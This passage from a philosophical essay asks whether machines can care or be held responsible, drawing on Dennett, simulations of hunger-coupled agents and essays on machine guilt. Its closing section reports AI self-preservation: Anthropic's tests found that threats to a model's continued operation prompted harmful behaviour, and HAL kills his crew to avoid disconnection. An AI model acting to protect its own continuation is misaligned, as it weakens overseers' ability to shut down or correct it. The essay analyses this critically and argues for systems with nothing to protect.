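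The agent with cognitive empathy closely matches the objection to Dennett, because it has all the relevant information about its starving Partner and does nothing. The result is not very surprising, since Yoshida and Man worked out in advance that a Possessor rewarded only for its own energy does best by always eating. Nothing it could learn about the Partner would make passing food the better choice. The agents that helped did so because the programmers had made the Partner's hunger count, and had chosen how much, not because being vulnerable had led them to care.

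The simulation also doesn't test whether vulnerability is necessary. Yoshida and Man never tried an agent with no needs of its own whose drive depended entirely on the Partner's energy. By the arithmetic above, such an agent would pass the food every time, and the Partner would do better than with any of the other agents. The agents' own hunger may be realistic, but it didn't make them generous.

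### Reading another's need from one's own

In the first simulation, the Possessor had direct access to the Partner's energy. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, replaced this with something more like a face, an outward expression of five numbers produced by each agent's energy. The Possessor learned which of its own expressions went with which of its own states, then used this to interpret the Partner's expression.

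On the row of squares, when the Possessor had learned to read expressions in this way, pairs with full empathy survived for 2,812 steps on average, compared with 342 for pairs with cognitive empathy alone. A Partner that started with its energy at the ideal level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so cognitive empathy alone barely helped the Partner survive.

When the Possessor had full empathy but hadn't learned to interpret expressions, it read them more or less at random, yet the pair still survived for 1,182 steps. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this, and it didn't happen in the simpler version. Perhaps a rough sense that the Partner's state mattered was enough to produce some useful feeding, but they say the result needs further study.

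This experiment offers a reason Dennett didn't give for his fourth premise, that the robot's body should be human-like. The method works because both agents express hunger in the same way. If a robot winced as we do when hurt, it could use its own winces to interpret ours. A robot on wheels with no face couldn't make that comparison, but it could learn what a wince means from labelled photographs, just as it could learn from text that people who say "I'm fine" often aren't.

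### Dennett on parts that care

Dennett had long explained the mind by dividing it into simpler and simpler parts, until a mechanical switch could do the job of each. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he took a different view, drawing on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk that develops the idea, describes him as suggesting that a genuine mind has to be built from parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring and agency. Unlike a transistor, a nerve cell has needs, because it has to keep itself alive.

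Deacon's simplest case of purpose is a pair of physical processes, each of which would soon exhaust itself if it ran alone. If each slows the other down, both last longer. The pair then maintains itself through what its parts do, unlike a rock, which lasts only because it is hard to break. More elaborate forms of purpose could develop from pairs like this.

*Desire homuncularism* illustrates the difference with a company and a volunteer club. If a company replaces its accountant, it still aims to make money. If three members who love roses leave a gardening club and three who want to grow vegetables join, the club's aims change, because they come from what its members want. The club is also harder to fool, because someone would have to deceive its members one at a time, whereas changing the numbers in a spreadsheet could satisfy the company's aim on paper. On this view, AlphaGo, the program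 that beat the best human players at the board game Go, has a rich model of the game but only a thin goal, and language models may be similar.

The comparison makes it plausible that goals with many sources are more firmly connected to the world, but it is less convincing about responsibility. A company that dumps solvent in a river to save money has a single, thin goal, as AlphaGo does, yet people readily blame it. They may really be blaming its managers, who have wants of their own. If so, the example is weak evidence about whether a machine with no managers inside it can be responsible.

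If Dennett's later view is right, his plan for Cog lacked something no upbringing could have supplied, because Cog's parts were ordinary motors and processors. That wouldn't mean a mind must be alive. *Desire homuncularism* defines the requirement by how the parts work, and accepts that a machine could in principle meet it.

### Could a robot sign a contract?

Two years later, Dennett (2019), in *What Can We Do?*, raised a different problem. The essay appeared in the collection *Possible Minds*, and *Wired* published an adapted version, Dennett (2019), *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*. Dennett had once asked students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not for an owner. The difficulty was that the robot would have to have, and deserve, the legal status of a morally responsible agent, not that it would have to understand the clauses.

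Dennett thought that robots, like Superman, are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise". Locking up an AI would hardly inconvenience it, unless its makers gave it an artificial wanderlust that it couldn't switch off. Taking it apart wouldn't kill it if somebody had kept its software. To consider how such invulnerability would affect human morality, he imagined people making weekly backups of themselves. Someone could jump off a high bridge without a bungee cord on Saturday and return on Sunday from Friday night's copy.

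In 1996 Dennett used the possibility of copying to argue that a childhood is only a practical need. In 2019 he argued that machines that can be copied would make poor partners to a contract. The two claims are compatible, because a copy could know everything that a responsible agent knows and still have no reason to fear the consequences of breaking its word. But the later claim requires an agent to be vulnerable to those consequences, a condition that the 1996 essay on HAL never mentioned. HAL might fail this condition simply because its makers kept records good enough to copy it from.

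A promise can be credible even when the person making it has no penalty to fear. A dying man can promise his daughter that he won't tell her brother a secret. Nobody could punish him in time for breaking his word, but she may well believe him because he has kept her secrets for forty years. Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* calls it "a bit bleak" to say that we can trust only those we can punish, and asks whether morality has other grounds. Dennett's condition is more reasonable between strangers. A lender who can't tell whether a borrower is honest wants to know what the borrower would lose by not paying.

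It's also unclear that a backup makes a robot immortal. Suppose a household robot breaks its promise to take an old woman to her husband's grave, and the manufacturer destroys it and starts up last week's copy. If the copy is a different robot, the one that broke the promise was mortal despite the backup. But the copy may be the same robot, in which case it has survived and still owes her an apology. Dennett could answer that a penalty deters only those who dread it, and that a robot which regards the copy as itself won't dread destruction. That seems right, but then the robot's credibility depends on what it cares about, and the ability to copy it matters only because it affects what the robot has reason to fear.

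The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* denies that a blameworthy machine has to be able to suffer. The essay describes future military robots that feel no pain and have moral abilities only within their own field of work. If such a robot bombed soldiers who were surrendering, it could have "machine guilt", which requires three things:

- a way to represent that it has done wrong;
- a way to represent how serious the wrong was;
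- a mechanism by which these change how it judges similar acts in future.

The essay compares the robot's correcting itself after criticism to human guilt, which leads people to do the same. But a spam filter also corrects itself when its user rescues a message from the junk folder, so the comparison with guilt depends largely on whether the robot represents the bombing as a *wrong* and not just as a mistake. People don't seem to require that a robot can suffer before they hold it accountable. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told participants that they had lost a game. 65% of them held the robot accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable.

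Dennett didn't want engineers to solve the problem by making robots vulnerable. He argued that "we're making tools, not colleagues", and that tools should have no feelings to hurt and no fear of death. In his last years he also warned against "counterfeit people", according to Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025). In 1994 he had hoped that the robot Cog would want company and praise, but by 2019 he thought that humanlike touches in a machine were false advertising.

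### The danger of having something to lose

A machine can have a stake in what happens without having flesh. Ma and Narayanan imagine a program that has to earn money online and could lose its server if it ran out. Its need is as artificial as the hunger of Yoshida and Man's agents, but it would affect what the program did next much as rent affects what a tenant does. If mattering consists of such effects, as Dennett held in 1994, a bank balance could give a machine the stake that a body would. Véliz would still object that the program doesn't feel anything when the balance falls.

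Having a stake can also make an agent worse. In Yoshida and Man's first condition, the Possessor has needs and lets its Partner starve. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that the two main triggers for harmful behaviour in Anthropic's tests were a threat to the model's continued operation and a conflict between the model's goals and the company's. HAL killed the crew when he believed they were about to disconnect him. *Desire homuncularism* likewise concludes that an AI indifferent to its goals is easier to shut down safely than one that really cares about them.

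Man and Damasio's proposal therefore depends on the link to other people at least as much as on the vulnerable body, and someone has to design or train that link. Anthropic's later results suggest that training can change how a system treats people without giving it anything to protect. Whether the changed behavior amounts to concern is uncertain, but a system with nothing to protect may be preferable for most purposes. A household robot that would do almost anything to avoid being switched off is a much worse choice for looking after an old woman than one that doesn't mind, even though it is a better candidate for blame.
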